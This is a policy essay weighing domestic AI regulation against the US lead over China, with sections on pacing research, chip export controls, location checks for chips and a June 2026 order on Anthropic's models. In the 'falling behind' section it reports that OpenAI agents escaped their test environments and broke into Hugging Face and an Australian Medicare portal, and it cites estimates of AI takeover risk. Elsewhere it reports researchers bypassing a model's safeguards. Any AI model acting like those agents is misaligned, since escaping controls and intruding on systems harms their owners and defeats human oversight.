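Most publicly known enforcement of China's AI rules concerns content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, largely because of rules on labelling AI-generated material. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC punished apps including Jianying, a popular video editor, and Jimeng AI for labelling violations.

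Official interest in other dangers is newer. In July 2026 Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, but Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, attributes it to concerns about data leaks and invented facts. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) report in *AI Safety in China* that in September the CAC drew attention to loss of control over AI and to biological risks. The same month, TC260 published a new version of its safety framework that also covers AI agents and open-source models.

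Chinese developers still decide for themselves how to handle most of these risks. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its unreleased models into three tiers (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Models in the lowest tier are weaker than the best open-weight model available, those in the middle tier match or beat it, and those in the top tier have reached the frontier. An internal committee must approve the open release of any model in the upper two tiers. DeepSeek tests these models without the safeguards it uses on its own website, because people who download the parameters don't get those safeguards.

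That is a sensible way to test an open-weight model. But the tiers are relative, so if a rival released a dangerous model, DeepSeek could release a more dangerous model than before without committee approval. The policy is also voluntary. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that a Chinese law at least as strong as California's would make Beijing's calls for cooperation on safety more believable.

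A public chatbot faces a stricter release procedure in Beijing than in San Francisco, so American critics of regulation are wrong that China leaves its developers alone. They are closer to the truth about catastrophic risks, on which China has few identifiable binding rules.

### Do rules slow innovation?

The best-known numbers come from *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), which compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Relative to the United States, the number of European deals fell by about 18% and the average amount raised per deal by about 40%. Some of the money may have moved to American companies, in which case the comparison counts it twice, as a European loss and an American gain. The study also covers only the first months, when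 investors were still working out what the law meant.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied French companies with just under 50 employees. French labour law imposes many extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees. Companies just below that size were less likely to innovate when demand for their products grew, apparently because success would have pushed them over the threshold. The economists estimate that the rules reduce French innovation by a little over 5%, mostly by discouraging small improvements rather than radical ones.

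We can't learn much about frontier AI from either result. Young companies that depend on personal data are very different from a lab that spends billions of dollars on chips. The American state laws also have a threshold, $500 million in annual revenue, but a company would have to turn away a lot of customers to stay below it, just to avoid publishing a safety plan. Both studies are a better guide to what happens to small companies that build products on AI models.

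Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, doesn't think digital rules explain why Europe is behind. As Abiri summarises her argument, shallow capital markets divided by national borders, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour law hold European start-ups back far more than the GDPR does. The timing supports her, since Europe had failed to produce a Google or an Amazon long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. But she grants that compliance is expensive, especially for smaller companies. Bankruptcy and labour rules are also law, so her argument shows that general business law can matter more than rules written for technology.

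The EU's AI rules are too new to show whether regulating AI at home gives China the lead. The AI Act began to require some transparency in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mills.

Abiri goes further than Bradford and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. Britain's financial regulator lets new companies test products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The US drug regulator's median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set deadlines and let the agency charge fees. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors said clear regulation would do most to help the market grow.

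This evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. The sandbox was faster than Britain's normal licensing, but that doesn't make it faster than having no licence. Drug reviews improved because they had been so slow, and a 9.9-month review of an AI model would be longer than most estimates of America's lead. Abiri presents the investor survey as early data on AI regulation, but the investors were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. He is more convincing when he says that the design of regulation matters more than the amount. He concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year after the financial crisis.

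### What American law asks for

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to a handful of very large developers. The duties in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026):

| Law | Starts | Main duties | Must officials approve a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | August 2023 | security assessment, filing, official tests | in practice yes, for public services |
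| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | no |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | no |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | similar to the other two, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | no |

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, and New York sets the same limit for a first violation. That is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the laws rely more on publicity than on fines.

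OpenAI and Google told the White House in 2025 that they preferred one national framework to 50 state ones, and Google asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies can fairly complain about 50 sets of definitions and deadlines, but complying with the three laws so far is easier than that because they require much the same documents.

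By December 2026 members of Congress were proposing much stronger rules, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator but set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

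Critics and supporters of the state laws disagree about their hidden costs. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* bases its estimate on the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities and together spend about $20 million a year. Similar tests costing a company $25 million would add 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI labs said personnel, complexity and delay would bring the true figure closer to 1%, and the post allows another 1% for later rules such as outside audits.

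Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that nobody can separate compliance from the rest of a company's work. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but they slow the company by much more than that. Rules also tend to grow, as they did for banks after 2008 and for airlines after the September 2001 attacks, and ambitious young researchers may not want to work under them.

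The point about friction is good, but the blog doesn't measure it and acknowledges that most current proposals don't yet have such an effect. The worry about researchers looks weaker than it did. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development.

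Both blogs express more concern about rules for the people who use AI. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required schools, hospitals and employers to assess their systems for discrimination every year, notify everyone affected by an automated decision and let them appeal. A large lab can pay lawyers to handle this, while a small clinic might decide not to adopt AI. If Jeffrey Ding is right that wide use matters more than invention, rules like Colorado's could harm America more than anything in SB 53.

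### How much of the lead would a rule use up?

Suppose American labs are seven months ahead in released models and would stay that far ahead without new rules.

A rule that adds 2% to the cost of training leaves a lab with slightly less computing for the same money. Effective compute (hardware times efficiency) grows about fifteenfold a year by the estimates used earlier. The time needed to make up the difference is:

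t = ln 1.02 / ln 15 = 0.0073 years

That is less than three days. Even a 10% increase in cost would take only 13 days to make up.

A one-month review before each release shortens the lead more, but only once. The first model comes out a month late, which cuts the lead to six months. The lab keeps working on the next model during the review, so that model is also only a month late and the lead stays at six months.

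This holds only if the lab can use the new model internally during the review. Otherwise it loses some research progress as well. If each new model makes research 20% faster, a month without it sets the lab back five or six days, and this happens again with every model.

A rule that slows research itself shrinks the lead the most. A lab that works 10% more slowly does 10.8 months of work in a year, so it loses 1.2 months every year. At that rate, a seven-month lead lasts just under six years.

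If regulation slowed American labs, Chinese labs would probably slow down too, because they learn from American methods and train on American models' answers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely. If a six-month lead takes twelve months to close, Chinese labs would move at half their present speed without American work to draw on. A 10% slowdown in America would then slow China by about 5%, and the lead would shrink by 0.6 months a year, instead of the 1.2 months it would shrink if Chinese labs kept their present speed.

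| Effect of the rule | Lead after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs 2% more | 6.9 months | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| One-month review before release | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Six-month review before release | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Research 10% slower, China unaffected | 5.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Research 10% slower, China 5% slower | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

On these figures, the existing state laws threaten the lead only if Strange Loop Canon is right about friction, and right by a wide margin. Slowing all research by 10% would matter within a few years, but publishing a safety framework seems unlikely to slow it that much. An approval procedure like the MONITOR Act's might shorten the lead by a month or eliminate most of it, depending almost entirely on how quickly officials work. A fixed deadline for the review would therefore protect the lead more than a shorter list of tests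 would.

AI companies already accept delays of this size when they think the danger is serious. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A rule that prevented one such setback could save at least as much time as companies spend complying with it.

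There is a separate objection to holding models back, which is that the delay may hurt the wrong people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long two groups need to find a substitute for a withheld model. Capable attackers, who can steal a model or copy it through its answers, find one at a rate of 0.95 a year in the baseline case. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, find one at a rate of 0.70. The chance of having a substitute after t years is:

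P = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

After one year, 61% of such attackers have a substitute, but only 50% of defenders do. Commey chose these rates for illustration. His model doesn't imply that immediate release is better, because releasing immediately would also help less capable attackers. Giving selected defenders early access could avoid part of the problem, but only if they finish protecting their systems before the attackers find another way in.

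### Could America afford to slow down on purpose?

Some of the people who built the frontier models now want much more than transparency. By September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for pacing, which Parrack defines as deliberately keeping frontier research below its top speed while still deploying AI. In 2023, Amodei had told Congress that pausing work on AI would only "hand over its power" to adversaries who don't share American values.

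Parrack argues that the United States can pace its AI development without losing its lead because its chips give it, by his estimate, nine times China's computing power. If China has one unit of compute and spends half of it on research, it has half a unit left to run AI for its companies and armed forces. The United States could match that research with half a unit and still have 8.5 units left, 17 times as much as China. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run many more copies.

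The calculation treats each country as a single lab. American companies compete and don't share their results, so three labs that each wanted to match China's research would use 1.5 units in total. That still leaves 15 times as much as China has. It would be a more serious problem if Beijing made its labs pool their chips. Parrack gives a leading American lab a 3.5-fold advantage over one Chinese counterpart, which would shrink to 1.2-fold against three such labs working together.

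How hard could an American lab brake without falling behind? In Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a sample company spends 64% of its compute on making its models more capable. The proposal is to cap that share and have auditors check it. If a Chinese lab also spends 64%, an American lab with 3.5 times the compute needs only 18% to do as much research:

64% ÷ 3.5 = 18%

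Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. At 15%, the American lab would have 82% as much research compute as the Chinese one. If research speed is roughly proportional to the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, the American lab would work at 91% of the Chinese lab's speed and lose about a month of its lead each year. Pacing on this scale looks sustainable for several years if the two labs' methods are equally good and the ratio of 3.5 is right.

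The US can regulate AI at home and keep its lead only while China is short of chips. Astral Codex Ten quotes a 2025 IFP projection that large American chip sales to China would cut the US advantage in newly added compute from between 10 and 30 times to about two. If sales similarly cut the ratio in Parrack's figures from nine to one to two to one, a single American lab's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 0.8. The lab would then have to spend 82% of its compute on research just to keep up, leaving no room for a cap.

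So export controls and domestic AI rules affect each other. Someone who wants American labs to have time for safety has a strong reason to keep chips from China. David Sacks has argued nearly the opposite. He opposes AI safety rules as a handicap in the race, but supports chip sales that would shrink America's lead far more than those rules would.

The lead is also vulnerable to theft. Parrack argues that it is partly an illusion if Chinese spies can copy a finished model overnight, and that pacing would give labs time to improve their security. Pacing would reduce this risk only if labs used the time that way. SB 53 does require developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models, but disclosure alone doesn't prevent theft.

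AI Futures Project says that America could speed up again if China came too close. America would have to notice in time, which is hard when estimates of China's current lag range from weeks to nine months. A training run also takes months to plan and complete. A government that waited for clear proof that China had caught up would probably act too late, so any pacing policy needs a margin of several months and good intelligence on China's progress.

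### Is falling behind the greater danger?

*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) argues that a lost lead may be harder to recover in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country that fell behind in missiles could always build more, but if AI helps to build better AI, the leader may improve faster than anyone else can follow. On that view, even a small risk of losing the lead is unacceptable.

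Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model doesn't obviously produce military dominance, because manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI does become powerful enough to make those irrelevant, there is no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

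Whether a rule is worth its cost comes down to a comparison:

reduction in the chance of disaster × harm of a disaster > increase in the chance of losing the lead × harm of losing it

AI Futures Project gives an example in which AI has a 75% chance of permanently taking control from humans if development goes at full speed, and a 40% chance if it is regulated. If a Chinese victory were as bad as an AI takeover, regulation would be worth even a 34-point increase in the chance of losing to China. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 1% could accept an increase of at most one point. People who agree on the facts about Chinese AI can therefore still disagree about regulation because they estimate the risk of a takeover differently.

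Smaller harms are less speculative. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into Hugging Face and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. These incidents show that the labs' own precautions can fail, though they don't prove that AI will take over.

Abiri replies to Thiessen that no lead in AI lasts long enough to justify the risk. He points out that the best American model's lead on a popular leaderboard shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months. Leaderboard percentages are a poor measure of ability, but he is right that American labs have not been able to keep new capabilities to themselves for long. If both countries drop their safeguards to gain a few months, each will face a rival with the same dangerous technology.

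But a short lead can also make each month more valuable. At the rate AI has been improving on programming tasks, a model with a seven-month lead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as a rival's model can, compared with 2.8 times for a six-month lead. If a government could use that advantage immediately, for instance to find and repair flaws in its own networks, it might reasonably want to keep it.

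The stronger objection to Abiri is that American rules protect people only until a Chinese lab releases an equally capable model without similar safeguards. If a terrorist can download that model six months later, the American rules have only delayed the harm. The delay still has some value, and slower American progress would probably slow open-weight models elsewhere, as *America First* also suggests. But lasting protection would require China to accept similar limits.

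How to get China to do so is an open question. IFP recommends using the existing AI talks between Washington and Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. Anthropic expects safety talks to go best if the United States first secures its advantage in compute. AI Futures Project thinks China might follow if America slowed down first, because Beijing also wants AI to be safe. The United States could tighten its chip controls and slow its own labs at the same time, but Beijing might well take the tighter controls as evidence that the slowdown was insincere.

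## How should chip controls be designed?

People who think computing power decides who leads want to restrict every way of getting it: finished chips, the tools and memory needed to make them, and rented data centres. In April 2026 Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee that giving China the best AI chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race" (Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026)). People who think talent decides who leads expect Chinese engineers to find substitutes, so they want a short list of controls or would trade the controls for something Washington needs from Beijing.

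Congress was close to settling part of this argument in December 2026.

### What Congress may soon write into law

On 8 December Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on the bill within days. It would then need Senate approval and President Trump's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so one of the surest ways to pass a measure is to attach it to that bill.

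| Measure | What it would do | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | ban Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months, cap sales of weaker ones and require licences for large-scale remote access | in the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | require a way to detect the diversion of exported data-centre chips | in the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | restrict more chip-making tools and press allies to do the same | in the defence bill, softened |
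| Remote Access Security Act | give BIS clear power to regulate renting | separate bill, still pending in June |

The South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) sets out the bill's terms. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence for chips above a set performance level. For weaker controlled chips, shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers receive. Commerce would also have to send Congress each application and draft licence at least 15 days before approving it. A few days before the bill's text came out, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) had described a 30-day window for Congress to block licences.

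Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the Overwatch Act, says it writes the president's existing policy into law, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). That is largely true of the chip limits, since the January 2026 rule already included the 50% cap. The act would make a bigger change by preventing BIS from reversing the policy on its own, as it did with the H20.

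Nvidia helped defeat a similar measure in 2025. When Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate on 3 December, Banks said the company had spent $5 million lobbying against that bill and now claimed to support it. Huang did not recall the comment. The same day, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the new measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). His was the last approval they needed to enter the defense bill.

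### Should the performance threshold move?

A fixed threshold gets stricter every year as American chips improve. The H200 has about 40% of the processing performance of a Blackwell GPU. If the best American chip keeps doubling in speed every two years and the H200 remains the best chip China can buy, that share will fall to 10% in four years. This would give people who think compute decides who leads in AI nearly everything they could want from chip controls, and exporters would know the limit years ahead.

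The threshold becomes a problem once Chinese factories reach it themselves. A ban on chips that Huawei can make in quantity denies China nothing and protects Huawei from competition. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, a think tank, points out in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the October 2022 rules treated 16- and 14-nanometre manufacturing processes as advanced when the leading manufacturers were already at seven and five. He says Chinese chipmakers have since moved well past those processes.

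Triolo wants a sliding scale, with a standing panel of industry experts and regular updates. He suggests defining the cutting edge as Nvidia's Rubin generation, or as Feynman, due in 2028. Suppose the rule let China buy chips k years behind the best, and speed doubled every two years. Then:

speed of the best chip allowed ÷ speed of the best chip = 2^(−k/2)

If the US allowed chip sales to China after a two-year delay, China would get chips half as fast as the best available. With a four-year delay, they would be a quarter as fast. Nvidia would keep a market in China, and Chinese buyers would have a reason to wait for the next American chip instead of investing in Huawei's. But China's disadvantage per chip would stop growing, and companies would lobby to shorten the delay. If the rule blocked only Rubin and newer chips today, Nvidia could sell China Blackwells, which have 2.5 times the H200's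 performance.

The defence bill combines the two approaches by fixing the threshold for 18 months and then letting officials change it. If the bill became law around the new year, officials could raise the threshold in mid-2028, when Feynman should be arriving and Blackwell will look old. But old chips still add computing power, and a threshold doesn't limit how many of them China may buy.

### How many H200s would matter?

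A limit on each chip's performance is easy to check, because an official can read the data sheet before the chip ships. But it doesn't limit the total computing power that buyers can acquire. Chinese companies lawfully bought about 1.5 million H20s, all under the limit.

In early 2026 American cloud companies held about 16 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million from all sources. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so it counts as one. To close a share s of the gap, China would need:

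H200s = s × (16 million − 2.8 million)

Selling China 1.32 million H200s would close a tenth of its chip gap with the US, if American customers still got all the chips they would have bought. If factories can't make any extra, each H200 sold to China is one fewer for an American company. Each sale then narrows the gap by two chips, so 660,000 would be enough to close a tenth of it.

| Share of the gap closed | H200s needed if American supply is unaffected | H200s needed if they all come out of American supply |
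|---|---|---|
| 5% | 660,000 | 330,000 |
| 10% | 1.3 million | 660,000 |
| 25% | 3.3 million | 1.65 million |
| 50% | 6.6 million | 3.3 million |

If twelve customers each bought the reported maximum of 75,000 chips, they would close about 7% of the gap, or 14% if the chips came out of American supply. That difference is a good reason for the Overwatch Act's requirement that, before approving a sale, Commerce certify that the exports won't undermine American supply or divert factory capacity.

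The gap is also growing. If American companies take 15 million of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia should ship in 2026, and China adds one million, then 1.3 million H200s would close only about 5% of the new gap.

If the concern is a Chinese lab reaching the frontier, the limit per customer matters at least as much as the national total. One customer's allotment of 75,000 H200s has about 37 times the combined calculation speed of the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3.

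The 50% cap is loose by comparison, and it protects the lead mainly because American companies now buy mostly Blackwells. Washington could instead choose the overall ratio it wants to keep, R, and work backwards:

chips allowed = (American compute ÷ R) − Chinese compute

To keep a ratio of five to one, the United States could allow 400,000 H200s (16 ÷ 5 − 2.8 = 0.4 million). But ChinaTalk's 90% range for Chinese compute runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the limit would be 1.4 million chips at the bottom of that range and zero at the top. Setting a good limit depends on knowing how many chips China has already smuggled and rented, which American officials know least about.

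### Chips, tools or memory?

A ban on finished chips hurts Chinese labs within months, while a ban on chip-making tools takes years to have its full effect. But the tool ban is easier to enforce, because ASML sells only a few dozen extreme ultraviolet machines a year. Each machine is harder to hide than a server and is useless without spare parts and maintenance.

The two kinds of control also affect each other:

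| | China can buy tools | China can't buy tools |
|---|---|---|
| **China can buy chips** | more compute now, with the means to replace American chips later | more compute now, but continued dependence |
| **China can't buy chips** | less compute now, with both a reason and the means to replace them | less compute now and for longer, with strong pressure to invent tools |

The worst policy for Washington is to ban chip sales to China but allow sales of chipmaking tools, because Chinese chipmakers then get both guaranteed customers and the machines to supply them. The early controls came close to this, since Chinese companies kept buying many of ASML's machines after losing access to Nvidia's best chips. Selling chips while blocking tools is at least coherent, and people could support it if they doubt that a short-term chip shortage achieves much.

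The MATCH Act targets chipmaking tools, naming the older ASML machines that SMIC depends on and the bonding machines that join chips together, including the layers of high-bandwidth memory. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the bill, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that China can buy today. An earlier version would have forbidden companies such as ASML to service restricted machines in China, while the softened version would require them to get American permission.

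Triolo would instead lift every control on memory and memory-making tools. He argues that each Chinese factory cut off from foreign tools gives Chinese toolmakers a place to learn, and that they learn fastest on memory, which is easier to make than processors and doesn't need the finest lithography. What they learn then helps with processors. He adds that the AI boom has made memory scarce, so the controls hurt buyers worldwide.

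The point about training grounds fits what Dan Wang says about process knowledge, and it is the best argument against tool controls. But memory limits Huawei's output in 2026, so lifting these controls would help China where it is weakest. That makes this the most damaging concession on Triolo's list for anyone who thinks compute matters. His worry about Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories is easier to address. The defence bill exempts existing plants whose owners are based outside the countries of concern, so the Korean companies' existing plants should be exempt without CXMT getting any tools.

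### Selling chips or renting them

The owner of a rented chip in a data centre in Malaysia or Texas can cut off a Chinese customer, but nobody can take back a chip that has been sold and shipped to Shenzhen. Someone who wants to delay China without pushing it towards Huawei might therefore prefer renting chips to selling them. Chinese labs would get computing power and foreign companies would get the revenue, while Washington could still have access cut off.

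But a lab that finishes training on rented chips can download the model and keep it even if the cloud company later cuts off access. Cutting off access is useful only if someone is monitoring what the customer does, and a cloud company may not know who its customer is. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* proposes that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and monitor high-risk work. Banks have had such duties for decades and still miss shell companies, so this would reduce hidden rentals but not end them.

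BIS's legal power to regulate remote access is also uncertain. It has repeatedly advised that renting chips isn't an export, and the Remote Access Security Act would change the law so that BIS could regulate it. The law firm Mayer Brown argues in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the bill's existence shows Congress thinks BIS needs new authority. The November rule avoided the problem by restricting the export of chips to data centres with large Chinese tenants. The defence bill would go further by making Commerce require licences for the remote access itself. That would matter most for chips already in place, where BIS can now only threaten to withhold future shipments.

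### Can older chips keep China on Nvidia's software?

David Sacks and Jensen Huang have argued for selling China chips a generation or so behind, to keep its developers "addicted" (a word Triolo quotes) to American technology. Huawei's software is still a weakness, as DeepSeek found with R2, and it would improve more slowly if fewer developers used it.

But Chinese labs don't need new H200s to stay dependent. ChinaTalk estimates that about two-thirds of their computing power already comes from chips they bought from foreign companies, smuggled or rented, and most of those are Nvidia's. Beijing can also refuse the offer. Triolo says Beijing reacted badly to the talk of addiction and probably told companies not to buy the H20. If IFP's estimates for the H200 are right, Washington would give up much of its advantage in computers for training AI by selling the chip, and would barely slow China's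 push for its own chips.

The question is mostly theoretical for now. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter. The case for selling would improve if the new rules ended smuggling and rental, because Chinese developers would then have to learn to use Huawei's chips.

### Finding chips that have gone missing

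All of these designs depend on enforcement. CSIS thinks BIS has too few people and tools to follow chips through global supply chains. The Megaspeed case supports that assessment, since the government relied on Nvidia, which had sold the chips, to do the audit. CSIS wants a larger enforcement budget, more investigators, better software for tracing shipments, and attachés in transit hubs such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong.

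Inspectors don't have to count every chip. If a share m of a customer's chips is missing and an inspector asks to see n of them, chosen at random by serial number, then:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

In its first audit, Nvidia could not find about 37% of Megaspeed's chips. At that rate, asking to see ten chips at random would have exposed the problem 99% of the time. If only 1% were missing, an inspector would need to ask for about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding out. Arriving without warning is harder, but it matters because an owner who knows the date can borrow chips or move them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill on this point. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allowed "periodic" audits but didn't say they had to be random or unannounced.

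That version also let Commerce choose among several methods, including electronic location checks. One way to do such a check is by timing. The chip holds a secret key, and a trusted server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

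maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within five milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres from it. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away.

CSIS lists virtual private networks, relays and artificial delays as ways to cheat a location check. They would defeat a check based on internet addresses, but they work badly against one based on timing, because adding a delay can only make a chip look farther away. To fool a timing check, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a device near the server. Timing is less useful between Hong Kong and neighboring Shenzhen, because a chip could cross that border with almost no change in its reply time.

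Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. As CSIS says, a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. A missing response is also hard to interpret, because some data centres keep their chips off the internet for security and large cloud companies rarely run all of their chips at once. The checks would be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

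The direct cost looks small. CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 trusted servers. Even $12.5 million comes to only about $2 for each of the 5.9 million chips Nvidia is making this year. A software update also avoids the two or three years that critics say it takes to change a chip design, and the March version of the bill allowed a year instead of the original six months. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits, which makes it harder to argue that tracking can't be done.

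CSIS is more worried about trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and other governments might also dislike chips that report to an American server. CSIS proposes having NIST, the US standards agency, test the technology first and giving faster licences to customers who volunteer for checks. Smugglers won't volunteer, but BIS will have fewer companies to investigate if honest buyers do.

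### From chips to models: the order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the United States tried applying export controls to AI models that were already in use. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. According to Mayer Brown, an American company had reportedly told officials that researchers had bypassed the safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploit them.

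Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. It thought the order rested on a "misunderstanding" and warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

A second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Commerce ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic then brought Fable 5 back with extra cybersecurity safeguards (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's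 advanced AI models*).

The order's legal basis was weak. Commerce treated using a model over the internet as an export, which contradicted its long-standing advice on remote access. It also restricted foreigners everywhere under a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. One customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government withdrew the order after 18 days, so it apparently did not have to defend its reasoning for long.

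Under any law, it would still be harder in practice to control who uses a model than who buys a chip. An exporter ships a chip once, to a buyer named on the invoice, while a model answers millions of people whose nationality the company has never asked about. In April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposed several layers of control, because better algorithms let labs do more with the chips they have. One layer would restrict which queries people may run on a model, at what scale, and who may run them. Such a system needs identity checks in place before an emergency, and it still wouldn't cover China's open-weight models. The trusted-partner list of 26 June was closer to this system than the original ban was.

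Foreign developers used the opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, promising access without borders. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese lab, advertised Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate".

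Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the three releases as responses to the order. The marketing may have been, but models take more than a day or two to build, so at least the first two must have been nearly finished already. They also mention that Singapore's national model and one from the United Arab Emirates build on Qwen, but Qwen is attractive for reasons unrelated to American export law, including its price. The order probably confirmed a fear more than it changed which models people used. But chip controls had mostly affected China and suspected transit countries, whereas this order cut off customers in allied countries overnight.

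### Allies, rare earths and bargaining

The MATCH Act would give the Commerce Department 150 days to write its rules. If allies didn't adopt similar rules, the United States would extend its controls to their equipment. Busan Ilbo reports that the Dutch government has called this reach beyond US borders unacceptable. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the US policy would impose a significant cost on the Netherlands.

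The threat could work, since ASML's machines contain American technology. But it could also persuade foreign toolmakers to stop using American parts, which would weaken later controls. Chatham House thinks allies need a steady American policy to follow, and says they didn't get one when the White House relaxed limits on chip sales while Congress tried to tighten them. It is hard to ask the Dutch to give up Chinese customers permanently if Washington may let American sales resume next year.

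China can also retaliate. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which go into cars, electronics and missile guidance systems. It widened the rules on 9 October and later suspended the expansion. Triolo blames the American chip controls for these restrictions and expects them to constrain Washington for a decade.

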